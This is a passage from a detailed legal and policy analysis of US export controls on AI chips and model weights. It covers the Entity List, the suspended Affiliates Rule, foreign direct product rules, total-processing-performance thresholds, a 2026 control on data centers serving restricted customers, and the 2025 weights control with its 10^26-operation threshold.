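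The process can still be quick when the government wants it to be. In October 2025, BIS listed the Chinese trading arm of Arrow Electronics, an American electronic parts distributor. Ten days after the company took action, BIS allowed it to resume normal business, according to Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单”* (2025). BIS formally removed one Chinese entry in November.

#### Why an American company cannot be listed

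ECRA authorizes "a list of foreign persons and end uses" that threaten national security and foreign policy. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) cites this provision as part of its legal authority. Section 744.11 separately bars BIS from using it to list a US person.

BIS cannot put an American AI developer on the Entity List, although it can send the developer a letter. BIS could delete the prohibition in its own regulation without advance notice, but it cannot change the statute. A government lawyer might cite the term "end uses," which is not limited by nationality, or the Secretary's general power to take other necessary actions. Neither seems enough. The restrictions Congress attached to the list apply to exports, reexports and in-country transfers, so even a listed end use would not cover a domestic sale. A foreign subsidiary that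 is a separate company can be listed even if its parent is American, as happened with Arrow.

#### Huawei and Zhipu

BIS added the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates to the Entity List in May 2019, after US prosecutors had charged Huawei with violating sanctions on Iran. The listing took effect on May 16, five days before the Federal Register printed it. Exporters then needed a license to send the listed companies any item subject to the EAR, and BIS reviewed applications under a presumption of denial.

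A complete cutoff would also have hurt telephone companies that already used Huawei equipment, including some in rural America. Four days after the listing took effect, BIS issued a temporary general license for work such as maintaining existing networks and phones. It was meant to last 90 days, but BIS kept extending it until August 2020. BIS later attached product rules to some Huawei entries so that they covered certain chips made abroad.

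In January 2025, BIS listed the Chinese AI developer Zhipu and several of its subsidiaries, saying they were helping to modernize China's military through advanced AI research. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and would not substantially affect its business.

The listing made it unlawful to send chips, software or technology subject to the EAR to Zhipu without a license. It did not order Zhipu to stop developing models or prevent Americans from downloading the models it published, because the Entity List restricts only what goes to a listed party.

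### The affiliates rule

A listing has traditionally covered only the named party and any branches that are not separate legal entities. A separately incorporated subsidiary could keep buying unless BIS listed it too. Fenwick's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule* explains that the Treasury Department's financial sanctions also cover companies at least half owned by blocked parties, but that BIS had not extended its listings in this way.

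On September 29, 2025, BIS issued an interim final rule that adopted the same test. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025), the rule immediately extended the restrictions to foreign companies owned 50 percent or more by parties on the Entity List or on a separate list of military end users. It also covered companies owned by certain parties under Treasury sanctions.

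Exporters had to count both direct and indirect ownership and add together the shares of different listed owners, according to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025). If one listed company owned 30 percent of a chip distributor and another owned 20 percent, the distributor was covered, even though neither controlled it. Restrictions also passed down a chain of ownership. If a listed company owned half of a holding company that owned half of a data center operator, the operator was covered, even though the listed company's share of it was only a quarter.

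Exporters had to start checking ownership at once, and many could not readily get the information. A Chinese buyer's shareholders may include investment funds that do not disclose their own investors. BIS provided only a limited temporary general license to ease the change.

The Affiliates Rule was in effect for six weeks before the government suspended it as part of a trade deal with China. The Treasury Secretary announced the suspension on television on October 30, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Was It a Bird?* (2025), and the White House confirmed it two days later. The suspension began on November 10, 2025, and was due to end on November 9, 2026. Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) advised companies to keep examining their foreign customers' affiliates in the meantime.

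BIS extended the one-year suspension by two months, through January 10, 2027. It filed the extension on November 5, 2026, and published it on November 9, the last day of the original suspension. The Taiwanese outlet DIGITIMES, in *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026), treated the extension as helping the truce. BIS did not address the comments it had received on the rule but promised to consider them in later rulemaking.

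BIS stayed the rule without repealing it, so the restrictions return after January 10 unless BIS acts. Until then, exporters can sell to a listed company's separately incorporated subsidiary unless another restriction applies. They still cannot use the subsidiary to pass goods to its listed parent.

### Temporary denial orders

The Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement can issue a temporary denial order without first hearing the other side if BIS shows that the order is necessary in the public interest to prevent an imminent violation. BIS can meet this test by showing that a violation is about to happen or that past conduct makes one likely. In an ordinary enforcement case, BIS begins with a charging letter that states the essential facts of the alleged violation, and the accused can contest it.

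A temporary denial order normally bars a person from taking part in any transaction involving items subject to the EAR, and it forbids others to supply such items to that person. It lasts up to 180 days, and BIS can ask to renew it. In April 2022, BIS used these orders against Aeroflot and two other Russian airlines that had flown aircraft in violation of new controls. The person can appeal to an administrative law judge, who makes a recommendation to the head of BIS.

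Unlike the Entity List, a denial order can apply to an American company. But BIS can issue one only when it expects a violation, so it cannot use one to stop a lawful export.

### Choosing among them when hours matter

If officials learn on a Friday evening that a distributor will fly AI chips to a suspicious buyer on Sunday, the obvious choice is to phone the distributor. One authorized official can make the call, and the distributor must then stop the shipment. Letters work especially well for advanced chips and AI models because few companies make them. In August 2022, notices to two companies covered most of the powerful AI chips that China could buy. Letters are less useful once the chips have passed to dozens of resellers, because BIS would have to find and notify each one.

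If many sellers could supply the same buyer, a listing is better because it binds them all. Its main drawback is that the vote and publication take time. A listing also warns the buyer, who may start ordering through an affiliate or a front company. While the committee deliberates, BIS can send letters under section 744.11 to the suppliers it knows about, on the same standard of reasonable cause, and list the buyer afterwards.

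A denial order suits someone who is likely to ignore a license requirement. If an exporter received a letter and kept preparing to ship, BIS would have the evidence it needs of an imminent violation. The usual form of the order would be extremely blunt against a large chip designer, because it would halt the company's other exports along with the dangerous one.

Even a weekend's delay may be too long for model weights, because someone with access to the file and a fast connection could copy it abroad within hours, before any committee met or the Office of the Federal Register opened. Oral notice might arrive in time, but only if BIS knew whom to call and that person was willing to obey.

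## How do US controls reach chips made or used abroad?

Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips, and many of those chips go to customers in other countries without passing through the United States. A shipment from Taipei to Frankfurt is not an export from the United States, but BIS can still require a license for it under a foreign direct product (FDP) rule, which puts a foreign-made item under US control because it was made with American technology, software or equipment. Since November 2026, BIS has also restricted whom data centers abroad may serve with their chips.

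### A test in two parts

BIS's foreign-direct product (FDP) rules are in section 734.9 of the EAR. According to BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, each rule has a product part and a part about the destination, end user or end use. A rule makes a foreign-made item subject to the EAR only if the item meets both parts.

An item can satisfy the product part by either of two routes:

- **Direct use of technology or software.** The item is the "direct product" of technology or software that the rule lists. BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) defines this as the immediate product that results directly from using the technology or software.
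- **The factory.** A plant outside the United States made the item, and the plant or a "major component" of it is itself the direct product of listed American technology or software. Any equipment essential to production counts as a major component, including testing equipment.

US controls based on factory equipment reach many advanced chips made abroad. An advanced chip passes through hundreds of machines, and American companies design many of them. One essential American-designed machine is enough to meet the equipment condition, even if its maker built it outside the United States.

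The other part of the test usually depends on "knowledge" of where the item is going or who is involved. Under the EAR, a seller has knowledge if it is certain of a fact or aware that the fact is highly probable. Officials can infer awareness if a seller willfully avoids the facts, so a seller cannot protect itself by declining to ask.

An item that meets the test in a foreign direct product (FDP) rule does not necessarily need a license, as BIS (2022) clarified when it gathered the FDP rules into one section. The seller determines whether a license is required in the same way as for American-made goods.

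### A chip designed in London and made in Taiwan

Suppose a London company designs an AI chip as powerful as Nvidia's H100 and has it made by a foundry in Taiwan, a factory that makes chips for other companies. The London company uses American design software, and the foundry uses American etching machines. Neither company is American, and the chip contains no American parts.

The relevant foreign direct product (FDP) rule is the one for advanced computing. Its product part covers AI chips in entry 3A090, computers in 4A090, and some related items. The chip is powerful enough for 3A090, and the factory route applies because the foundry cannot make the chip without the etching machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not need to rely on the design software, which gives it a weaker argument because the software's immediate product is a design file rather than a chip.

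The destination part is now almost always met. In November 2024, it covered three groups of countries, with exceptions for some allies, and companies headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5, wherever they were located. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* extended it to "any location worldwide" in January 2025. BIS kept that wording in November 2026 when it removed most of the rest of the rule, according to Morrison Foerster.

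So the chip is subject to the EAR wherever it goes. The buyer determines whether the seller needs a license:

| Buyer | License needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A German company in Frankfurt with European customers | No | No license requirement applies to Germany or to this use |
| The same company, if it will rent very large amounts of computing power to a Chinese firm | Yes | The end-use control of November 2026 |
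| The Frankfurt subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes | The parent's headquarters |
| A Malaysian company in Johor | Yes | Malaysia is one of the five countries added in November 2026 |
| An American company's data center in Johor | No, but the seller must report the transaction | An exclusion for companies headquartered in the United States |
| A company in Shanghai | Yes, with a presumption of denial | The destination, and a shipment that starts in Taiwan |

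The London company may not know which machines the foundry used. BIS offers a model certificate that a supplier can use to state that an item would be subject to the EAR. The certificate is optional, and BIS does not regard it as the only check a company should make.

### Huawei and the Entity List footnotes

BIS developed its best-known FDP rule to restrict Huawei. After BIS added the company to the Entity List in May 2019, Huawei kept designing its own chips and having them made in Taiwan. The listing did not stop this because it restricted only items subject to the EAR, and most of these chips were not.

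In May 2020, BIS extended its control to foreign-made chips that Huawei had designed, if the factory used certain American equipment. Huawei could still buy chips designed by others until August, when BIS began covering foreign-made items whenever Huawei took part in the transaction. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei in mid-September.

BIS attached the rule to Huawei's entries through a footnote, so exporters call it the footnote 1 rule. It covers any item made with the listed American inputs, even an ordinary phone processor or an unfinished wafer. But it applies only when the seller knows that a company marked with footnote 1 is a party to the transaction, or that the item will go into something such a company makes or buys. The advanced computing rule covers far fewer products but applies to every buyer.

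In 2022, BIS reused the Huawei approach against Chinese organizations that it linked to advanced computing and weapons of mass destruction, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*. Their Entity List entries carry footnote 4. The table compares the versions of the rule that matter most for AI, using BIS's text of August 2026.

| FDP rule | Foreign-made products covered | Buyers, uses or destinations covered |
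|---|---|---|
| Footnote 1 | Any item made with the listed inputs | Transactions involving a company marked with footnote 1, such as Huawei |
| Footnote 4 | Any item; the list of inputs also includes some encryption software and technology | Transactions involving a company marked with footnote 4 |
| Footnote 5 | Specified chip-making equipment | Companies marked with footnote 5, and plants making advanced chips in Macau or Country Group D:5 |
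| Supercomputer | Any item made with the listed inputs | Use in a supercomputer in China or Macau |
| Advanced computing | AI chips, computers containing them, and related technology | Anywhere in the world |

In an emergency, BIS can cut a foreign company off from many foreign suppliers as well as American ones by adding a footnote to the company's Entity List entry. It can also write a new FDP rule for an entire country. On February 24, 2022, less than 24 hours after Russian forces crossed into Ukraine, BIS published a fact sheet explaining two such rules for Russia and Belarus.

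### Legal basis and foreign objections

ECRA authorizes controls on items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", whether Americans or foreigners move them. The Act does not define that phrase, and BIS defines it by regulation. A foreign company challenging an FDP rule could argue that using an American machine in Taiwan is too weak a link to give the United States jurisdiction over every chip the machine helps make.

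The government can reasonably reply that BIS already had FDP rules in 2018, when Congress passed ECRA and kept the existing regulations in force. But those rules mainly covered military and other security-sensitive items going to certain countries. Congress's acceptance of them is weaker support for a rule that covers every item sent to a named company, or every AI chip in the world.

Foreign courts might refuse to enforce an FDP rule, but foundries have a practical reason to comply. They depend on American machines, spare parts and software, and BIS could cut off a foundry that ignored the rule.

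Other governments have objected to this kind of control for decades. In 1982, the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. The European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality and so could not give the United States jurisdiction over companies in Europe. Reagan lifted the controls within five months.

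BIS has since tried to win allies' support by exempting those that adopt similar controls. Its December 2024 package on chip-making equipment exempted countries such as Japan and the Netherlands on this basis, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. An exempted government controls its own companies' exports, which avoids most of the dispute over jurisdiction.

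China responded to the same package by restricting critical minerals for US military users, as The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) reported. In October 2025, it went further and announced a control on foreign-made goods that contained Chinese rare earths or depended on Chinese rare-earth technology. The control works much like the US rule, which makes it hard for Washington to object in principle. China suspended it a month later under the trade truce.

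### Which chips need a license

BIS measures a chip's computing power by its total processing performance (TPP). In simplified form:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. It performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which are half as long, so its TPP is the same. Multiplying by bit length prevents a chip from seeming more powerful just because it works with shorter numbers.

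In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) divided 3A090 into one paragraph for the most powerful chips, 3A090.a, and another for the tier below them. A data center chip falls into 3A090.a if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with high enough performance per square millimeter. The H20, with a TPP a little under 2,400, fell just below both tiers, so BIS had to restrict it by letter in April 2025.

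Whether a chip needs an export license depends on where the recipient is based as well as where the chip is going. Since November 17, 2023, exporters have needed a license to send covered chips to a company based in China or another D:5 country, or to its subsidiaries anywhere in the world. Some exporters became unsure of this after BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traced the confusion to the way BIS had rolled back that rule. On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that the license requirement had remained in force throughout. A company that took the May 2025 announcement as permission to supply a Chinese subsidiary in Singapore without a license could therefore have been breaking the law for a year.

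### The H200 and sales to China

On January 15, 2026, BIS moved some chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS gave Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 has about the same TPP as the H100 but much faster memory, while the MI325X is just under the TPP limit.

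An exporter still needs a license. To qualify for case-by-case review, it must meet several conditions that the Bureau of Industry and Security set out in the rule:

- Sales to China must not delay orders from American customers or take foundry capacity away from chips for them.
- The computing power shipped to China and Macau can be at most half of what the exporter has shipped to American customers in the same product.
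- The buyer must screen its customers, and no military user or party on the Entity List may get the chips or remote access to them.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment in the United States.
- The exporter must list any intended remote users from China, Russia and six other countries.

If Nvidia had shipped 600,000 H200s to American customers, it could send up to 300,000 to China. A chip designed only for the Chinese market, like the H20, would have no American sales, so it could not qualify.

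The policy applies only to exports from the United States. A Taiwanese foundry that ships H200s directly to Shanghai still faces a presumption of denial, so the chips have to travel to the United States first. On the day the policy took effect, President Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on such chips entering the country on their way to foreign customers. Baker McKenzie (2026) interpreted the two measures together as fulfilling his December 2025 promise to allow H200 sales in return for a quarter of the revenue. ECRA forbids charging for a license application and the Constitution forbids taxing exports, but by requiring a test in the United States, the government could tax the chips as imports.

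Oddly, the policy can also be stricter on Chinese companies' operations abroad than on those in China. An application to supply H200s to a Chinese cloud company's data center in Shanghai gets case-by-case review, but an application to supply its subsidiary in Frankfurt faces a presumption of denial.

BIS kept the power to tighten the policy again without amending the regulation. It can revoke a laboratory's qualification by letter "at any time and for any reason." Any exporter using that laboratory then loses case-by-case review until it finds another. BIS could slow the whole trade within a day by disqualifying every laboratory.

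### The end-use control on data centers

A Chinese company that cannot buy enough advanced chips can rent them in another country and use them over the internet. BIS concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power this way was not subject to the EAR. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* says that US export controls therefore did not bar data centers from selling remote access, even where exporting the chips would have required a license.

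The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to give BIS power over remote access, but the bill also needed the Senate's approval. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), many people saw a gap in BIS's existing authority. Without waiting for a new law, BIS issued a rule in November 2026 that works within its existing power over chips.

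The new section, 744.24, still requires a license for moving a chip or changing its use, which ECRA clearly covers. The data center's customers from Macau or the D:5 countries determine when that requirement applies, but the section does not declare remote access to be an export. BIS thus avoided directly contradicting its old opinions, although it greatly reduced their practical value.

This approach is limited for data centers inside the United States. Installing chips in a Virginia data center involves no export, reexport or in-country transfer, so the section does not prevent the data center from renting those chips to a Chinese company.

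#### What the seller must know

The exporter must judge the data center's plans at the time of the transaction. Suppose a distributor sells 2,000 chips to a Thai data center operator whose main customer is a Chinese AI developer. The distributor needs a license under section 744.24 if it knows this or is aware that it is highly likely.

BIS expects chip exporters and data centers to examine their customers closely, including whether people in the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control them. This can be hard when the customer is a new company in Singapore or Dubai owned through a chain of investment funds.

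#### How much computing power is significant

The control applies when access exceeds 12,000,000 TPP in total. To find the total for a group of chips, one adds up the TPP of each, the method in the EAR text reproduced by CustomsMobile. For H100s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Nvidia usually sells H100s in servers of eight, so the threshold is about 95 servers, or 760 chips. That is small compared with the largest AI data centers, but enough to train an advanced model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model in 2024, on chips that calculate about as fast as the H100. A cluster of 760 H100s would supply that many hours in roughly five months.

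One weakness of TPP is that it excludes memory, so an H200 counts the same as an H100 even though it runs many models faster. Another is that it measures speed rather than total work, so a threshold stated only in TPP treats a customer that rents 760 chips for a week the same as one that rents them for a year.

#### Linked data centers

An operator might try to stay under the threshold by splitting a customer's work between two buildings, but the rule adds up access across "linked data centers." Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

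If an operator rents a Chinese company 500 H100s in Johor and 300 in Batam, the sites provide about 7.9 million and 4.7 million TPP, each below the threshold. If the sites are linked, their combined total of about 12.6 million TPP exceeds it.

Cloud companies routinely connect their data centers, so a company with sites on several continents may have to count them together. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider setting apart the computing power they sell to customers from the restricted countries. It also identifies the threshold and the method of adding up access as key subjects for public comments.

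#### Later changes in use

The control still applies after delivery. If a data center in Jakarta buys chips for Indonesian banks and later offers 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, the change of use can itself require a license, even if the current owner bought the chips secondhand and had no part in the original export.

BIS treats a change in a chip's end use within a foreign country as an in-country transfer. An operator could argue that its end use has not changed, because it still rents out computing power. BIS would answer that the customer's use is what matters. The operator's argument is plausible, but "end use" describes training a model at least as well as it describes renting out a server.

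A foreign-made product that contains a controlled chip is also subject to the rule. BIS usually disregards US content that makes up a small enough share of a foreign-made product's value, a principle known as *de minimis*. Section 744.24 removes that exemption, so a Japanese server containing controlled chips is covered even if they account for only a small part of its price.

#### The exception for recommender systems

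BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems," such as software that chooses products for shoppers or videos for social media users. It said these systems did not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption helps Chinese shopping and video companies, which can serve foreign customers faster from data centers near those customers.

It also makes compliance hard to prove, because the same chips can rank videos one day and train a language model the next, and a data center may have little idea what its customer is running. An operator relying on the exception would be wise to limit the customer's use by contract and keep some way to check it. Otherwise, the operator could make an unlicensed change of use just because the customer started running something else.

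#### Existing services and the disputed past

Data centers that were already selling this much computing power to companies from the restricted countries "face future export restrictions" if they continue without a license after February 17, 2027.

That wording stops short of calling the continued service a violation, possibly because of a legal difficulty. A data center that lawfully received its chips in 2025 and still serves the same customer has neither moved the chips nor changed their use, so BIS would have trouble identifying an act to license. BIS can, however, require a license for that data center's next chip purchase, which is a serious threat to a business that must keep replacing its equipment.

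Lawyers have focused on BIS's assertions in the rule about the legal status of earlier data center projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. Morrison Foerster calls several of these assertions "significant but contestable." If such a project already needed a license, the chip exporter and the data center could face penalties for past conduct.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has described its license requirement in two ways, which could cause disputes. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026), BIS's May 2026 guidance required a license for sending chips "to" companies headquartered in the restricted countries. In November, BIS described the existing requirement as covering exports "for" such companies, and called the new control a "logical extension" of it. A Malaysian operator that buys chips to serve a Chinese tenant has arguably bought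 them for that tenant, but nobody has sent them to the tenant. The operator could add that BIS had said since 2009 that selling computing power was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS would struggle to penalize a company for relying on its published view, unless the arrangement was a disguised sale of the chips.

### The five added countries

The license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies whether or not a Chinese company will use the chips. For other countries, BIS replaced the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement with the earlier requirement for countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5.

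Because BIS exempted US-headquartered companies, an American cloud company can expand in Johor more easily than a Malaysian competitor. Section 744.24 gives it no similar advantage. The exporter needs a license under that section if it knows the American company plans to rent a Chinese company more than 12,000,000 TPP from the Johor site.

BIS also put pressure on governments, saying it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, new license requirements for chips, or a lower status in the export control system. ECRA gives BIS power over exports, so the government would need another law, such as a tariff statute, to restrict imports.

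### Presumptions for chip foundries

A foundry that produces chips from a design file may not know whether they are for a phone, a car or a data center, and a customer that plans to supply a restricted company has a reason to lie. In January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gave foundries and chip-packaging companies a procedure for dealing with this uncertainty.

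Under that rule, foundries and packagers must presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centers. They can overcome this presumption if the designer is one that BIS has approved or that qualifies as authorized under the regulations. They can also overcome it by checking the finished chip, for example by confirming that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors, too few for a leading AI chip. If the presumption stands, the chip needs a license wherever a 3A090.a chip would need one.

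In November 2026, BIS narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption for designers that are neither approved nor authorized. The ways that remain depend on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered. BIS aimed the change at designers in places where receiving AI chips requires a license. It said this would give the US government oversight of companies from certain countries that use advanced factories elsewhere.

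The new presumptions could affect companies that have nothing to do with AI. For example, a foundry in Taiwan may require proof of approved status, or a US license, before it delivers advanced car processors to the Malaysian firm that designed them, because the foundry would be liable for an unlicensed shipment if the processors turned out to be AI chips.

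## What did the 2025 control on model weights cover, and why did it end?

In the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, BIS put model weights on the Commerce Control List under a new entry, 4E091, and set a worldwide license requirement for advanced chips. A general rule on weights needs some measurable sign that a model is dangerous, and BIS chose the amount of computation used to train it. BIS issued the rule a week before President Biden left office, never enforced it, and removed most of it 22 months later.

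### The threshold of 10^26 operations

Entry 4E091 covered the weights and other learned values of unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security counted all training toward the total, including fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular task. It did not count collecting and preparing data.

An H100 chip performs at most about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data or for one another, so 40% of the maximum is a reasonable assumption. For a cluster of 30,000 H100s:

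990 trillion × 0.4 × 30,000 ≈ 1.19 × 10^19 operations per second

10^26 ÷ (1.19 × 10^19) ≈ 8.4 million seconds ≈ 97 days

With 100,000 chips, the same training would take about 29 days. Training with 8-bit numbers could roughly halve either figure.

BIS counted operations because it regarded them as a reasonable proxy for performance. Researchers had found that, for a given architecture, models trained with more computation tend to perform better. Developers also set a computing budget before training starts, so they would usually know in advance whether a model would exceed the threshold. BIS acknowledged that better measures might appear and said it would consider them.

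The Bureau of Industry and Security set the threshold at 10^26 training operations because the weights of models trained with less were already stored around the world, and foreign developers offered similar models. Government experts expected the next generation of models to make it significantly easier to do things that threaten national security.

### Published models and the moving threshold

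BIS excluded published weights from the control without deciding whether it could lawfully have controlled them. It knew of no published model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open models to small companies and independent safety researchers outweighed the risks.

The best published model could also raise the threshold. A note to the entry exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to train a model as capable as the best published one. If a developer had published a model whose capabilities took 3 × 10^26 operations to reach, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would no longer have been controlled. BIS reasoned that nobody would have reason to steal a closed model when a better one was free to download.

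A developer could decide for itself whether its model was exempt, using guidance on BIS's website or a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department. It could also ask BIS for a ruling.

BIS described the note as exempting closed models that were less powerful than the best open one, but the note compared models by the number of operations used to train them. That is a flawed measure of power, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. If a developer had published a strong model trained with only 5 × 10^25 operations, a weaker closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would still have needed a license on a literal reading of the note, even though anyone could download the stronger one.

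Some companies train a published model further on private data and don't publish the result. BIS exempted them if the extra training used no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the number set by the best published model, whichever was higher. Even 2 × 10^25 operations would have taken 30,000 H100s about 19 days, far longer than ordinary fine-tuning takes.

### Where the weights could go

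The license requirement applied to every foreign country, including close allies. BIS wrote in one passage that it would presume denial for every application involving these weights. In a more detailed passage, it said it would presume approval for 18 countries and denial for all others. The 18 were Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The list included only 10 of the European Union's 27 members.

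Most transfers to those countries would not have needed an application. A new license exception, Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), let companies based in the United States or a favored country receive weights anywhere except Macau and the D:5 countries, if they had certain security measures in place. BIS gave exporters until January 15, 2026, to comply with those security conditions, eight months longer than for the rest of the rule.

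The exception depended heavily on where a company had its headquarters. An American developer could have copied its weights to its own servers in Mumbai, which BIS thought might be necessary to give foreign customers good service. It could not have used the exception to give the same weights to an Indian cloud company or that company's London subsidiary.

BIS did not restrict the use of these models through apps or programming interfaces, so a customer in Mumbai could have sent questions to a model in Oregon without anyone needing a license under the new entry.

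#### Weights trained abroad on US chips

BIS also wrote a foreign direct product rule for weights. The rule treated a data center as a plant and the chips and servers inside it as the plant's major components. If a data center abroad used controlled chips to train a model that met the terms of 4E091, the weights became subject to the EAR wherever they were sent next.

A French company that trained such a model near Paris on Nvidia chips could have kept the weights in France, or shared them with a German company under the license exception. It would have needed a US license to send them to a Swiss bank. The model would have stayed under US control even if the company had fine-tuned it on uncontrolled chips or quantized it, which shrinks a model by storing each weight with fewer bits.

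The 2025 control extended US jurisdiction further than the chip rules do. A chip made in a Taiwanese factory with American machines is already under US control, and the weights of a model that a French company trained on that chip would have been too. A foreign developer could have objected that almost nothing in the weights was American.

#### Foreign staff

Many researchers at American AI companies are foreign citizens, and showing one of them controlled weights would have been a deemed export. BIS waived the new license requirement for a company's employees if the company or its ultimate parent was headquartered in the United States or a favored country. Because the waiver depended on the employer, a Chinese citizen employed by a San Francisco laboratory could have worked with the weights without a license, while a visiting researcher employed by an Indian university would have needed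 one.

BIS kept a separate antiterrorism control on the weights for Iran, Syria and North Korea, and did not mention it in the waiver. A laboratory with an Iranian employee would have been wise to ask BIS before giving that employee access.

#### Cloud companies and their customers

Suppose an Indian company's American subsidiary rents a cluster in Virginia, trains a large model there and collects the weights. The cloud provider has not exported anything, and because the subsidiary is not a foreign person under the EAR, giving it the weights is not a deemed export either. But the subsidiary could send the weights to its parent in minutes.

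BIS dealt with this by adding a "red flag" to its guidance for exporters. It warned cloud providers that they might have aided and abetted a violation if a customer of this kind exported the weights without a license. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for a license or tell the customer that one was needed. The warning applied to customers based anywhere outside the favored group, even in friendly countries such as Switzerland.

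A red flag does not by itself require a license, so the provider could have gone ahead with the training. But the risk of liability would have given cloud companies a reason to question such customers or turn them away.

### The limits on chips

The rest of the AI Diffusion Rule limited where developers could build clusters large enough to train these models. BIS changed little for companies from the favored countries operating there, and nothing for Macau and the D:5 countries. It set numerical limits for everyone in between, using the same TPP measure as its other chip rules. Converted into H100s, each with a TPP of about 15,800, the main limits were:

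| Buyer | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One company, each year, without a license | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| A whole country, 2025 to 2027, under ordinary licenses | 790 million | 50,000 |
| One approved data center company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same company by 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

BIS would have presumed approval for license applications until a country reached its limit, and then refused them. A country could have doubled its limit if its government gave the United States satisfactory security assurances. Approved data center companies had their own allowances, which BIS meant to keep about 12 months behind the clusters needed for the most advanced models.

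American cloud companies could seek a single approval for data centers around the world. In return, they had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. They could put no more than a quarter of it in countries outside the favored group, and no more than 7 percent in any one of those countries.

Under the national limit, a country could still train a model with 10^26 operations in about 58 days if it put its 50,000 H100s into one cluster running at 40% utilization. BIS evidently expected that buyers would spread the chips among many data centers and that the largest models would need far more computation by 2027.

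### BIS's reasons and the objections

BIS's main argument for controlling weights was that they are easy to copy. Unlike a chip smuggler, who has to move physical goods, a thief can send a file of weights anywhere in the world almost instantly, and nobody can reliably recall it. BIS gave the example of a terrorist organization obtaining an advanced model's weights and so gaining permanent access to everything the model could do. A thief could also remove the safeguards that developers add to stop a model from helping with weapons or cyberattacks, which is much harder to do through a chatbot.

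BIS wanted a worldwide requirement because weights could be stolen or diverted even from an ally with good export controls. Chinese companies had already used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips in countries where no license was needed. Releasing models abroad in stages would also give officials time to understand each generation and develop protections before it spread.

Chip sellers and foreign governments mostly attacked the rule's controls on chips. Nvidia said on the day the rule was released that it would give officials control over how American companies designed and marketed their products. Microsoft argued in February 2025 that countries outside the favored group would turn to Chinese suppliers. Two European commissioners complained that the rule divided EU members and said selling advanced chips to the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security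 risk.

The main weakness of the weights control was that it relied on counting operations. The 97-day training run in the example comes to about 70 million chip-hours. DeepSeek's V3 model took about one twenty-fifth as many, and the company had already published its weights when BIS issued the rule. A foreign developer could therefore produce a strong model without coming near the threshold. BIS could reply that it was aiming only at the most powerful models, and that the same efficient methods would produce still better ones on larger clusters. That is a fair defense, but it means the threshold would have needed frequent revision as training methods improved.

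The control would also have worked only while open models lagged behind closed ones. If someone had published a model as good as the best closed ones, the moving threshold would have exempted nearly everything the entry was meant to protect.

### From non-enforcement to removal

In May 2025, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and would formally repeal it later. The regulations remained law for another 18 months. Many accounts nevertheless say that the government repealed the rule in May 2025, and Kharon, a company that sells compliance data, wrote that BIS had "scrapped" it.

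| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 13, 2025 | The rule takes effect, two days before the Federal Register prints it |
| May 13, 2025 | Commerce announces that it will not enforce the rule and plans to rescind it |
| May 15, 2025 | The original deadline for complying with most of the rule |
| May 12, 2026 | Congress's auditors conclude that the non-enforcement policy is itself a rule |
| May 31, 2026 | BIS explains which chip exports still need a license |
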